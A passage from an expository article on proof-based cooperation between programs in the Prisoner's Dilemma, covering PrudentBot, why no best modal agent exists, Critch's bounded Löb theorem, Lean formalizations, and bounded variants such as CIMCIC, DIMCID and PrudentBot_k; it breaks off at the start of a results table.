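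A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 makes the same moves against DefectBot as X does, so PrudentBot defects against it as well. Two PrudentBots also defect against each other if one uses PA and PA+1 for its tests and the other uses PA+1 and PA+2. Demski's complaint that the difference between PA and PA+1 makes Löbian cooperation fragile is therefore right about PrudentBot, although it was wrong about plain FairBots.

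Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot can fix this problem by using a much stronger theory, PA+n for some large n, in the DefectBot test alone. With PA+2 in that test and PA still in the cooperation test, PrudentBot cooperates with all three of the opponents just described. The change makes it no less safe, because only the cooperation test protects it from exploitation.

A stronger theory doesn't help against opponents that act at random. Oesterheld considers a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the move. This program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so no sound theory proves that it always defects. His version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. (Oesterheld also notes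 that a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length raises open problems of its own.)

### What the DefectBot test can miss

The DefectBot test checks how an opponent treats only one program, so it can miss opponents it is meant to detect, those that would cooperate whatever PrudentBot did. For example, an opponent might cooperate with every program except those with exactly DefectBot's text. PA proves that this opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, so it passes both tests and PrudentBot cooperates.

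This opponent is nearly as indiscriminate as CooperateBot. A designer who submitted a copy of DefectBot with an added comment would get 3 points from it, while PrudentBot gets 2. So although the second sentence in PrudentBot's certificate is true, it establishes only what the opponent does in one further game, not that the opponent's cooperation depends on PrudentBot's. We have to guess the rest of the opponent's policy from that.

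### Why an agent has to consult a third party

Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent of rank 0, which reasons only about the match at hand, achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. A modal agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot must therefore refer to another agent in its definition, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

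To prove this, let X have rank 0. Its move against any opponent Z depends only on φ(Z(X) = C), because X's definition doesn't refer to any other agents.

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if φ("true") holds.
2. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Suppose PA does prove this.
3. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
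4. PA therefore proves that "FairBot cooperates with X" is equivalent to "true", so φ gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot.
5. X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

The two opponents cooperate with X for different reasons, but a modal agent of rank 0 can use only the fact that they provably cooperate. To tell them apart, an agent has to consider how they behave towards another agent.

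The theorem also bears on what FairBot's proofs establish about its opponents. FairBot proves the same sentence, "my opponent cooperates with me", about both PrudentBot and CooperateBot. This certificate does not distinguish PrudentBot, which takes advantage of programs that cooperate unconditionally, from CooperateBot, which never takes advantage of anyone.

### Why there is no best modal agent

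PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, which raises the question of whether some modal agent does best overall. The most demanding standard would require an agent to score as many points against each opponent as any program could score against that opponent. No program X can meet this standard, because someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

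That opponent has to recognise X's text, but restricting the competition to modal agents doesn't solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, there is some modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example is TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot:

TrollBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(DB) = C]

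Starting from world 0, PrudentBot's moves against DefectBot are C, D, D, D and so on. TrollBot's box is therefore true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects in return and gets 1. CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot, gets 2 from TrollBot, and a program that cooperates with DefectBot and nobody else gets 3. To get more than 1 from TrollBot, a program must cooperate with DefectBot, where it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so no program does as well as possible against both.

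Two other obstacles block a weaker standard, under which a good agent doesn't have to please TrollBot and only has to make the right move in each match, given how the opponent responds.

JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, so all modal agents must treat the two alike. A program that recognises FairBot's text can do better by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. JustBot cooperates with this program, which defects and gets 3. The best move against JustBot therefore differs from the best move against FairBot, but no modal agent can act on the difference.

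The remaining obstacle is opponents that are slow to cooperate. For each number K, an agent called WaitFairBot defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does. From world K+1 on, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every world from K up to the one just below. PrudentBot's cooperation test fails at world 1 because WaitFairBot defected at world 0, and both programs end up defecting. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) does reach mutual cooperation with this opponent. But Barasz and colleagues report that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. (They only sketch the proof because of its length.) Each such agent uses theories up to some fixed strength, so K can always be made too large for it.

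An agent could still meet a weaker standard. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents it is likely to meet, since they see no reason for anyone to write TrollBot or JustBot except to make a point. A later commenter on *Modal combat*, an article on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, is more pessimistic. The commenter thinks the evidence points away from any deeply useful notion of the best modal agent, and has moved on to agents that reason with probabilities.

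### Whether an agent should exploit CooperateBot

The case for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on the claim that it is right to defect against CooperateBot. Some people will see FairBot's leniency as a virtue, since CooperateBot cooperates with everyone and FairBot doesn't exploit it. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could consider this leniency no great fault.

Barasz and colleagues reply that we are too quick to picture CooperateBot as a person. In their example, you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, where it might have caused an outbreak, but it stayed mild. They say this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot if going out counts as your cooperation and staying mild counts as the virus's, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus.

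They admit that the example is facetious. They add that making people sicker has usually given cold viruses fewer chances to spread, so the virus would not gain by "defecting" and the game is not a true Prisoner's Dilemma on its side. But their argument applies to any natural process that cannot predict what you do. Such a process will act the same way whatever you decide, and with suitable payoffs it counts as a CooperateBot. In his announcement of the paper, LaVictoire says an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

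The objection to defecting against an unconditional cooperator is strongest when the cooperator's welfare matters. Barasz and colleagues answer that the payoffs should already include that concern. If you care enough about the other party to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarly, if a virus could predict your behaviour and adapt to it, it would not be a CooperateBot, and negotiating with it might make sense.

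This answer works for an agent whose payoffs describe everything it cares about, but it is less reassuring for a designer who has to write the payoffs down in advance. PrudentBot's tests can't distinguish a falling rock from a trusting person's program if both cooperate unconditionally. If the designer forgot to include the person's welfare in the payoffs, PrudentBot will exploit that person without making any mistake in its reasoning about the game. FairBot would have cooperated and scored one point less.

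## Bounded versions of Löb's theorem

On a real computer, the unlimited searches of FairBot and PrudentBot never end if no proof exists. Two FairBots would find their proofs and cooperate, but a FairBot that met DefectBot would search forever. No algorithm could replace the search in every case, because none can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it.

Barasz and colleagues were aware of this. They worked with unlimited proofs because arguments about proof lengths are untidy, and they called this a "bait-and-switch". They justified it by saying that logicians already knew bounded variants of Löb's theorem, so with the right parameters all the theorems in the paper would hold for programs that do stop. In 2021 they amended the paper's online record to say that this was unproved. Some readers had already doubted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the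 2013 workshop where the project began, acknowledged those doubts when it announced Critch's work on the problem.

The program FairBot_k searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Critch and his co-authors call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

```
FairBot_k(X):
    if PA has a proof of "X(FairBot_k) = C" with at most k symbols:
        output C
    otherwise:
        output D
```

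The number k is the program's *proof budget*, and it is part of the program's code. The sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" therefore mentions k too. If the shortest proof of this sentence is longer than k symbols, raising k gives the program more room but also changes both the program and the sentence to be proved. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that without this "glitch" he could probably have given a quick proof by citing the logician Pavel Pudlák, who had studied statements about the consistency of a theory up to a given proof length.

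### Why one fixed budget is not enough

The notation □_k p means that p has a proof of at most k symbols. The simplest bounded version of Löb's theorem would be that, for a fixed k, if PA proves □_k p → p, then PA proves p.

This version is false because PA proves □_k p → p for every sentence p, including false ones such as "DefectBot cooperates". Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so PA can prove whether any of them is a proof of p. If one is, then PA proves p, and □_k p → p follows. If none is, then PA proves that □_k p is false, and the implication also follows.

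The check gets longer as the budget k grows, and a single finite proof can't contain a separate check for every k. The useful assumption is therefore that one proof shows the implication holds for all k.

For each k, a consistent theory such as PA can prove that no proof of up to k symbols ends in a contradiction. It cannot prove the single statement that this holds for every k, since it would then prove its own consistency.

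### Critch's theorem

Critch published the theorem in a 2016 paper. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019) is the journal version. "Parametric" means that the sentence p[k] can change with k, as the sentence about FairBot_k does.

Let S be the proof system, which is PA or an extension of it, and let f(k) be a computable budget that never decreases as k grows. Suppose that S proves

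for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k],

and that f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log k. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that S proves

for all k > k₂, p[k].

Critch and colleagues call a sentence that meets the first condition "potentially self-fulfilling". They recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work, and the bounded theorem shows that a reasoner with limited time can also make such an argument.

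The condition on f(k) is needed because writing the number k takes about log k symbols. Let p[k] be the false sentence "k ≠ k", and let f(k) be half the number of binary digits in k. A proof that short can't contain k, so □_f(k) p[k] is false for every k and the implication holds trivially, even though p[k] is false. Critch and colleagues state the condition too loosely in their 2022 paper. They only require f(k) to exceed *some* multiple of log k, which it does in this example. The slip doesn't affect their results about programs, which use proof-length limits of k or k/2.

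The theorem also assumes that S is reasonably efficient. S must be able to express every computable function, write k in about log k symbols, and introduce abbreviations. It must also be able to check its own proofs efficiently. If p has a proof of n symbols, then S needs a proof of □_n p, which Critch and colleagues assume is at most some fixed multiple of n symbols long. Critch's general version allows this second proof to be longer, provided that f(k) is large enough to accommodate the extra length.

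### Where the proof spends its budget

The proof follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. The version below takes f(k) = k, which is the case FairBot_k needs, and writes p for p[k]. It uses these lengths:

- L is any length of at most a fixed multiple of log k, enough to write k a few times.
- g is a smaller budget inside k. One choice that works is g = (log k)².
- e is the length of the proof S needs in order to check a proof of g symbols.

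The diagonal lemma again gives a self-referential sentence ψ, which now also depends on k. S proves ψ ↔ (□_g ψ → p), so ψ is equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g symbols, then p". S proves every line of the table for all large enough k.

| Line | Sentence | Reason | Length spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □_k p → p | the theorem's assumption | none |
| 2 | ψ → (□_g ψ → p) | definition of ψ | none |
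| 3 | □_L (ψ → (□_g ψ → p)) | line 2, applied to one k | L, to write k |
| 4 | □_g ψ → □_a (□_g ψ → p) | line 3, distribution | a = g + L |
| 5 | □_g ψ → □_e □_g ψ | internal necessitation | e, to check the proof of ψ |
| 6 | □_g ψ → □_t p | lines 4 and 5, distribution | t = g + e + L |
| 7 | □_g ψ → □_k p | t is less than k | none |
| 8 | □_g ψ → p | lines 7 and 1 | none |
| 9 | ψ | line 8, definition of ψ | none |
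| 10 | □_g ψ | line 9, applied to one k | L, which is less than g |
| 11 | p | lines 8 and 10 | none |

Line 3 has a short proof because the proof of line 2 is one fixed text that covers every k. Applying it to a particular k in S only requires writing that number down. Line 4 joins this text to a supposed proof of ψ that is up to g symbols long.

Line 5 adds the most length. Given a proof of ψ, S must also prove that this proof exists, and e accounts for the extra length. The unbounded proof uses the same step, but length doesn't matter there.

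k has to be large because of lines 7 and 10, which place opposing constraints on g. Line 7 requires g to be small enough that a proof of g symbols and the check of that proof both fit within k. Line 10 requires g to be large enough to hold the proof of ψ, which consists of a fixed text and one copy of k. Both conditions hold for all sufficiently large k if g grows faster than log k and the length of the check for g symbols grows more slowly than k.

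Line 11 gives a single proof, of some fixed length, that p[k] is true for every k above the threshold. Specializing this proof in S to a particular k adds about log k symbols. When k is large enough, the resulting proof has fewer than k symbols, so a program with budget k will find it. This last step matters because □_k p only asserts that a proof exists, while the program has to find the proof itself.

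### FairBot_k against itself

To apply the theorem to FairBot_k and its copy, let p[k] be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". For every k, S proves from the code that FairBot_k cooperates if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, which is the formula □_k p[k] → p[k]. By the theorem, p[k] has such a proof once k is large enough, so both programs find it and cooperate. Most of Critch and colleagues' audiences predicted the outcome of this match incorrectly.

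If two designers write the program differently, let p[k] be "both programs cooperate" and take f(k) = k/2. Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and p[k] implies this in a few extra lines. A proof of p[k] with k/2 symbols leaves half of each program's proof-length limit for those lines, so the theorem applies as before.

If a designer sets k below the threshold, the two programs may defect, but nobody can exploit them if S is sound. Duclaux and colleagues point out that results that depend only on soundness hold at every budget, while those that depend on the existence of a proof hold only once the budget reaches some unknown size.

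Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic variant, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least 0.5 and a large enough budget, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.81. This variant offers less protection, because its opponent may sometimes defect while it cooperates.

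### Programs with unequal budgets

The results so far don't cover two programs with very different budgets. Suppose one FairBot has a budget of 1,000 symbols and the other has a budget equal to an arbitrary number with 2,000 digits. The first program has to prove a sentence about the second, whose code contains all 2,000 digits. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so the first program can't find one within its budget and defects. The second program then can't prove that the first will cooperate, because that is false, so it defects too.

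Critch's remedy is to let a program's budget grow with the length of its opponent's code. Let ℓ be the length of the opponent X's code, let G be an increasing function, and let b = k + G(ℓ). A program A_k is *G-fair* if S proves, for every opponent X,

□_b [X(A_k) = C] → A_k(X) = C.

In words, A_k cooperates if there is a short enough proof that X cooperates, where the length limit depends on the length of X's code. FairBot_k becomes G-fair if it searches proofs of up to b symbols instead of k.

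The robust cooperation theorem concerns two G-fair programs A_m and B_n, which may have different authors, code and budgets (m and n). If G grows fast enough compared with the resources needed to check proofs, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n both exceed r. A proof about this match has to mention both m and n, which takes about log m + log n symbols. For A_m, the budget m covers the symbols needed to write m, and the allowance G covers those needed to write n.

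Two programs can't both predict each other by simulation, because only the one with the larger time limit can predict the other. With proofs, the program with the smaller time limit can also establish what the other will do, because it doesn't have to repeat the other's search.

G-fairness is a weak requirement. Like FairBot's definition, it makes a proof of the opponent's cooperation sufficient for the program to cooperate, but it leaves open what the program does without one. Even CooperateBot is G-fair, because it always cooperates. A program that is both G-fair and unexploitable, such as the modified FairBot_k, therefore cooperates with a wide range of partners without having to recognise any of them.

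However, the threshold r depends on the two programs. If it takes a very long proof to show that B_n is G-fair, r will be high, even if B_n's code is short. No single budget k is enough for every G-fair partner, so a designer who has to choose k before meeting the other program can't be sure that it is large enough.

### Why it pays to be easy to verify

FairBot_k can act only on what it can prove within its budget. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. With a budget of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit into 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. FairBot_k makes the opposite error. With a budget of 10 characters, it defects even against CooperateBot, because it can't prove that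 CooperateBot cooperates.

Even with a larger budget, FairBot_k defects against programs whose code is too tangled to analyse. In the payoffs used so far, an opponent whose cooperation FairBot_k can verify gets 2 points, and an opponent that defects gets 1. An opponent that cooperates in a way FairBot_k can't verify gets 0, so it would have done better to defect.

A designer who expects to meet FairBot_k therefore has a reason to write a program that cooperates and to write it clearly. Critch and colleagues call this rewarding *legible* cooperation. They add that FairBot_k also rewards programs that reward legible cooperation themselves, because it cooperates with G-fair programs. They think this could powerfully affect a population of programs, but leave open the question of when a population that includes FairBots would evolve until every member rewards legible cooperation.

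A program's legibility depends on how long a proof of its cooperation has to be, not on how reliably it cooperates. CooperateBot is about as legible as a program can be, while a program that weighs many considerations before cooperating may be too complicated for FairBot_k to prove that it cooperates. A designer could remove useful but complicated parts of such a program just to make its cooperation easier to prove.

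Critch and colleagues also imagine two organisations that let each other's representatives inspect their policies, culture and staff. Both sides then sign a written prediction that they will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Each organisation already has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. Members of both can read the prediction and the records, conclude that the other organisation will cooperate, and act on that conclusion, so the prediction comes true.

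The document adds no means of enforcement, so it is not a contract, and most of the work is in adopting the policies and collecting the records. The argument resembles the more direct proof of Löb's theorem that Critch and colleagues hope to find. For now this is an analogy, because inspecting an organisation's culture cannot establish what it will do as firmly as a program's code determines its move.

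### The cost of the search

The time needed to check every string of characters up to the length limit grows exponentially with proof length. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10²⁹⁵ strings of up to 200 characters, far more than any computer could check. Critch and colleagues report that Oesterheld has called this amount of computation potentially prohibitive and argued that mutual simulation is more efficient.

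They reply that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. If each program's first candidate is the proof that the two programs cooperate, both will find it "in a tiny fraction of a second". Checking a proof takes far less time than finding one by brute force. Someone still has to find the proof, but that could be the designer, the opponent or a third party. The recipient doesn't have to trust the source, because a faulty proof will fail the check.

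A high threshold does not hinder such a match. The proof for a particular k is a fixed text plus about log k symbols, so a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ adds only a few numbers of about a hundred digits each. A program that tries this proof first never uses the rest of its budget.

This remedy helps only if a proof exists. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k must try every candidate before it may defect, so the search order saves no time. With any budget large enough to be useful, the search would be finite but too long to finish in practice, which makes FairBot_k hardly better than the unlimited FairBot. A program could stop after a few promising candidates, but the derivation requires that *any* proof within the budget make the program cooperate. If the program might miss some of these proofs, □_k p[k] → p[k] no longer follows from its code.

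Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real theorem provers, which use rules of thumb to decide what to try next. They conjecture that two FairBots built on such a prover could find the proof and cooperate while running on an ordinary computer, and they pose this as an open problem. They also ask how much the two programs can differ and still cooperate. A search that goes straight to the right proof has to rely on assumptions about the opponent's program, so it loses some of the flexibility that made FairBot better than CliqueBot.

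### Proofs checked by computer

Proofs about programs that search for proofs of limited length are easy to get wrong, and in 2026 several people began writing them in the proof-checking language Lean. Duclaux and colleagues did the most detailed work on these programs.

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets his efficiency assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues instead chose one system, PA with two extra symbols for cooperation and defection, and proved the properties they needed. An added axiom sets one of these symbols to 0 and the other to 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. They used this symmetry to settle the match between FairBot_k and CUPOD with the same budget, which Critch and colleagues had left open. FairBot_k defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the budget.

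The hardest part was bounding the length of a proof check, e in line 5 of the table. Within four days, Duclaux and colleagues had proved the bounded Löb theorem and the cooperation of FairBot_k with itself, on the condition that S can check its own proofs in a reasonable length. Proving this condition took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of a check is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, which grows with the 16th power of the proof's length.

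The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs of about g symbols, and g is much smaller than k. If g = (log k)², the check takes at most around (log k)³² symbols, and k eventually outgrows any power of log k. But ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, (log k)³² doesn't fall below k until k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The true threshold may be much lower, since this figure comes from an upper bound. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not compute it.

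The bound also affects programs with unequal budgets. The robust cooperation theorem follows from the bound only if G grows faster than ℓ¹⁶, which is 10⁴⁸ for an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code.

Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. A mistake by one of these agents can't turn a false statement into a theorem, because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, would reject the faulty step. The kernel can't check whether the definitions capture what the researchers meant by "program", "proof length" and "cooperates". Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions on which everything depends, so a sceptical reader needs to examine far fewer than 159,000 lines. The reader also has to trust the existing library of mathematical logic that the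 researchers built on.

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, and show that the other nine depend on an open question about proof length. They reason about the programs because running the proof searches would be impractical. They often show that a proof exists without writing it out, so someone would still have to supply the text of the right proof for a FairBot that is supposed to try it first.

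*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, covers nine programs that search for proofs of limited length. The researchers wrote the proofs for all 45 pairings by hand, and Lean checked them. They also built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem checked by Lean, and it proved 40 of the 45 results again without help. This is good evidence that much of the work can be automated, although people had already worked out the right answer in each case. The paper describes itself as the first Lean 4 formalization of proof-based open-source game theory, while Duclaux and colleagues believe theirs is the first in any such language to cover programs with limited resources.

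A third project, A. M. Berns's library *ModalAgents*, deals with the unbounded programs of Barasz and colleagues. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own, but it does not model proof length. It can confirm what FairBot and PrudentBot do with unlimited time, but not that any program with a budget would do the same.

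## Bounded PrudentBot and other conditions an agent can check

FairBot_k searches for a proof of the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me". A designer could choose another sentence, and a small change in wording can turn cooperation into defection. For example, CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. With a large enough budget, it defects against a copy of itself, unlike FairBot_k, which cooperates with its copy.

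PrudentBot tries to prove a second sentence in addition to the one FairBot tries to prove. Whether it still cooperates when its searches have a length limit depends on how the designer sets up the second search, and nobody knows whether the simplest version does.

### CIMCIC and the proof of an "if" sentence

FairBot_k searches the proof system S for an unconditional proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC, short for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation", which searches S for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too.

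```
CIMCIC(X):
    if S has a proof of "if CIMCIC(X) = C, then X(CIMCIC) = C"
       with at most k symbols:
        output C
    otherwise:
        output D
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable if S is sound. It cooperates only when it has proved that its cooperation implies X's cooperation, and because that implication is true, X cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

Two CIMCICs cooperate when k is large, even though each one first looks for a proof that its own cooperation will be matched and neither has an instruction to go first. Let p[k] be the sentence "both programs cooperate". An implication is true whenever its second half is true, so a few more lines turn a proof of p[k] with k/2 symbols into a proof of the implication that each program is looking for. S can therefore prove from the code that a short enough proof of p[k] would make p[k] true. By the bounded Löb theorem, S then proves p[k]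 when k is large. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and FairBot_k cooperate, since p[k] also implies the sentence that FairBot_k needs.

In logic, an implication is also true whenever its first half is false. CIMCIC would therefore pass its own test if it proved that it was going to defect. It would then cooperate, so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, CIMCIC never finds such a proof within its budget. The same loophole does decide the outcome in a program with slightly different wording.

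### DIMCID defects against everyone

DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise it cooperates. Critch and colleagues present it as a way to pre-empt exploitation. In an exercise marked "easy", they answer that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate when they play each other. This seems right because CooperateBot never responds to cooperation with defection.

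Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, when k is large enough. Let p be "DIMCID defects against X" and let q be "X defects against DIMCID". The sentence "if DIMCID cooperates, then X defects" is logically equivalent to "p or q".

1. DIMCID defects exactly when "p or q" has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" after a few more lines.
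3. A proof of p that leaves room for these lines therefore makes DIMCID defect, which makes p true.
4. S can prove line 3 from DIMCID's code for all large k, so by the bounded Löb theorem S proves p once k is large enough.

The argument never uses q, so it doesn't matter what X does. DIMCID finds a proof that it will itself defect. "I cooperate" is therefore false, which makes the implication true, and DIMCID defects because of it. The designer wanted to know whether cooperating would cause the opponent to defect, but an implication in S can hold without any causal link between its two parts.

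This result also settles the match between FairBot_k and DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues had left open. For large k, DIMCID defects. A sound proof system therefore cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, so FairBot_k defects too.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout CIMCIC gives DIMDID ("Defect If My Defection Implies Defection"), not DIMCID. The table below compares these programs when k is large. The last three columns show each program's own move.

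| Program | Sentence it tries to prove | Move if it finds a proof | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | you cooperate | C | C | D | C |
| CUPOD | you defect | D | C | D | D |
| CIMCIC | if I cooperate, you cooperate | C | C | D | C |
| DIMDID | if I defect, you defect | D | C | D | D |
| DIMCID | if I cooperate, you defect | D | D | D | D |
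| DIMCID with C and D swapped | if I defect, you cooperate | C | C | C | C |

The program in the last row cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof of its own cooperation is enough to make it cooperate. The first four programs make the same moves as one another against CooperateBot and DefectBot, so testing them only against those two opponents would not reveal that two of them defect against their own copies.

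### The symmetry argument for FairBot_k against CUPOD

Swapping C and D throughout FairBot_k, including in the sentence it searches for, gives CUPOD with the same budget. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that FairBot_k defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two play each other. Their proof also relies on the swap preserving the validity and length of proofs in their system.

1. FairBot_k searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot_k.
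2. CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD.
3. Swapping C and D turns each of these sentences into the other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither has.
4. If both had one, FairBot_k would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. This is impossible because FairBot_k is unexploitable.
5. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot_k defects and CUPOD cooperates.

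FairBot_k gets 3 points and CUPOD gets 0, whatever k is. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome for large k and considered arguing by symmetry, but they thought the argument wasn't quite valid because nobody had swapped C and D inside the proof checker. If the proof system wrote C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a sentence about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching sentence about defection.

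Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by not specifying which action is 0 and which is 1, but they also had to change how sentences name programs. A sentence normally refers to a program by the number that encodes its text. Swapping the action symbols doesn't change this number, so the new sentence would still be about the old program. They name each program with an expression that contains the action symbols, so that swapping them gives the name of the swapped program. Their proof covers only this system, and the match could in principle end another way in a system that treats the two actions differently.

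CUPOD cooperates with FairBot_k, but FairBot_k cannot prove this within its budget. CUPOD cooperates only because its own proof search fails, and it is hard to give a short proof that a search fails.

### Why a failed search is hard to certify

A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, while the only evidence of a failed search is that none of the candidates worked. S can prove that a particular search failed by going through every text of up to k symbols and showing that none is the required proof, but this proof of failure is far longer than k symbols.

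Duclaux and colleagues show that there is not always a shorter proof of the failure that fits within k symbols. Their counterexample is a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Suppose AntiBot plays its own copy and S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. AntiBot finds the proof and cooperates, so S has proved something false. If S is sound, no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols. It is a bounded analogue of Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "I am not provable". If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same budget, this sentence would also have a proof within that budget.

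The AntiBot example shows only that some failed proof searches have no short proof of their failure. Others might have one, and whether they do can determine whether two programs cooperate. DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues also study, runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and then plays the opposite of the opponent's move. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k has to prove within k symbols that its own search fails when it plays DefectBot. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate and get 2 points each. If not, FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while DBot gets 0.

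### The bounded consistency problem

The question about FairBot_k and DefectBot is closely tied to the consistency of S. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction".

Suppose S could prove a contradiction in somewhat fewer than k symbols. Any sentence follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would prove that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot_k. FairBot_k would find this proof and cooperate. A proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot therefore yields a proof that S has no contradiction within about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the proof of defection has at most k symbols, S proves Con(n) for an n that falls short of k by at most a multiple of log k. The proof of Con(n) exceeds k symbols by at most a multiple of (log k)².

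S proves Con(n) for every particular n, since this is a finite check. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, traces the question of how long the proof must be to Harvey Friedman. In 1979 Friedman showed that a proof of Con(n) in the theory itself needs at least about n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial length is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives both bounds for PA.

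These bounds leave a wide gap. If the exponents were ½ and 2 and n were a million, the shortest proof could have anywhere from a thousand to a trillion symbols. Pudlák also reports a better lower bound, roughly n/(log n)², for proof systems with a certain extra rule. That bound is still less than n, so it doesn't rule out a proof that fits.

The programs need a proof of length about n, so a polynomial bound on the length is not enough. Even a bound of 2n would be too weak, because a program with budget k cannot use a proof of 2k symbols. Whether a short enough proof exists could therefore depend on details that logicians usually ignore, such as how a system counts the symbols in a proof.

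Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem*, and as far as they know it is open. Six matches of their bounded PrudentBot depend on it, as do the nine undecided pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, including CIMCIC against CUPOD. Those two programs are not mirror images, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply, and they could both cooperate, both defect, or CIMCIC could defect while CUPOD cooperates. When they need a definite outcome for their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no proof of the required length exists, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

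### PrudentBot with one budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists (their Open Problem 9). They were interested partly because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBots, so it could drive them out of a population of programs and leave DefectBots with fewer programs to exploit.

The version that Duclaux and colleagues study has one budget and one proof system for both tests.

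```
PrudentBot_k(X):
    if S has a proof of "X(PrudentBot_k) = C" with at most k symbols
       and S has a proof of "X(DefectBot) = D" with at most k symbols:
        output C
    otherwise:
        output D
```

If S is sound, PrudentBot_k is unexploitable and defects against CooperateBot, for the same reasons as the original.

Cooperation between PrudentBot_k and FairBot_k is difficult to establish because the DefectBot test requires a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. FairBot_k defects there only because its proof search fails, so the bounded consistency problem returns. The same difficulty arises when two PrudentBots play each other, since PrudentBot_k also defects against DefectBot only because a search fails.

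The table gives the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues prove for large k under each assumption, with PrudentBot_k's move first.

| Opponent | If the needed proofs are too long | If they fit within k symbols |
|---|---|---|
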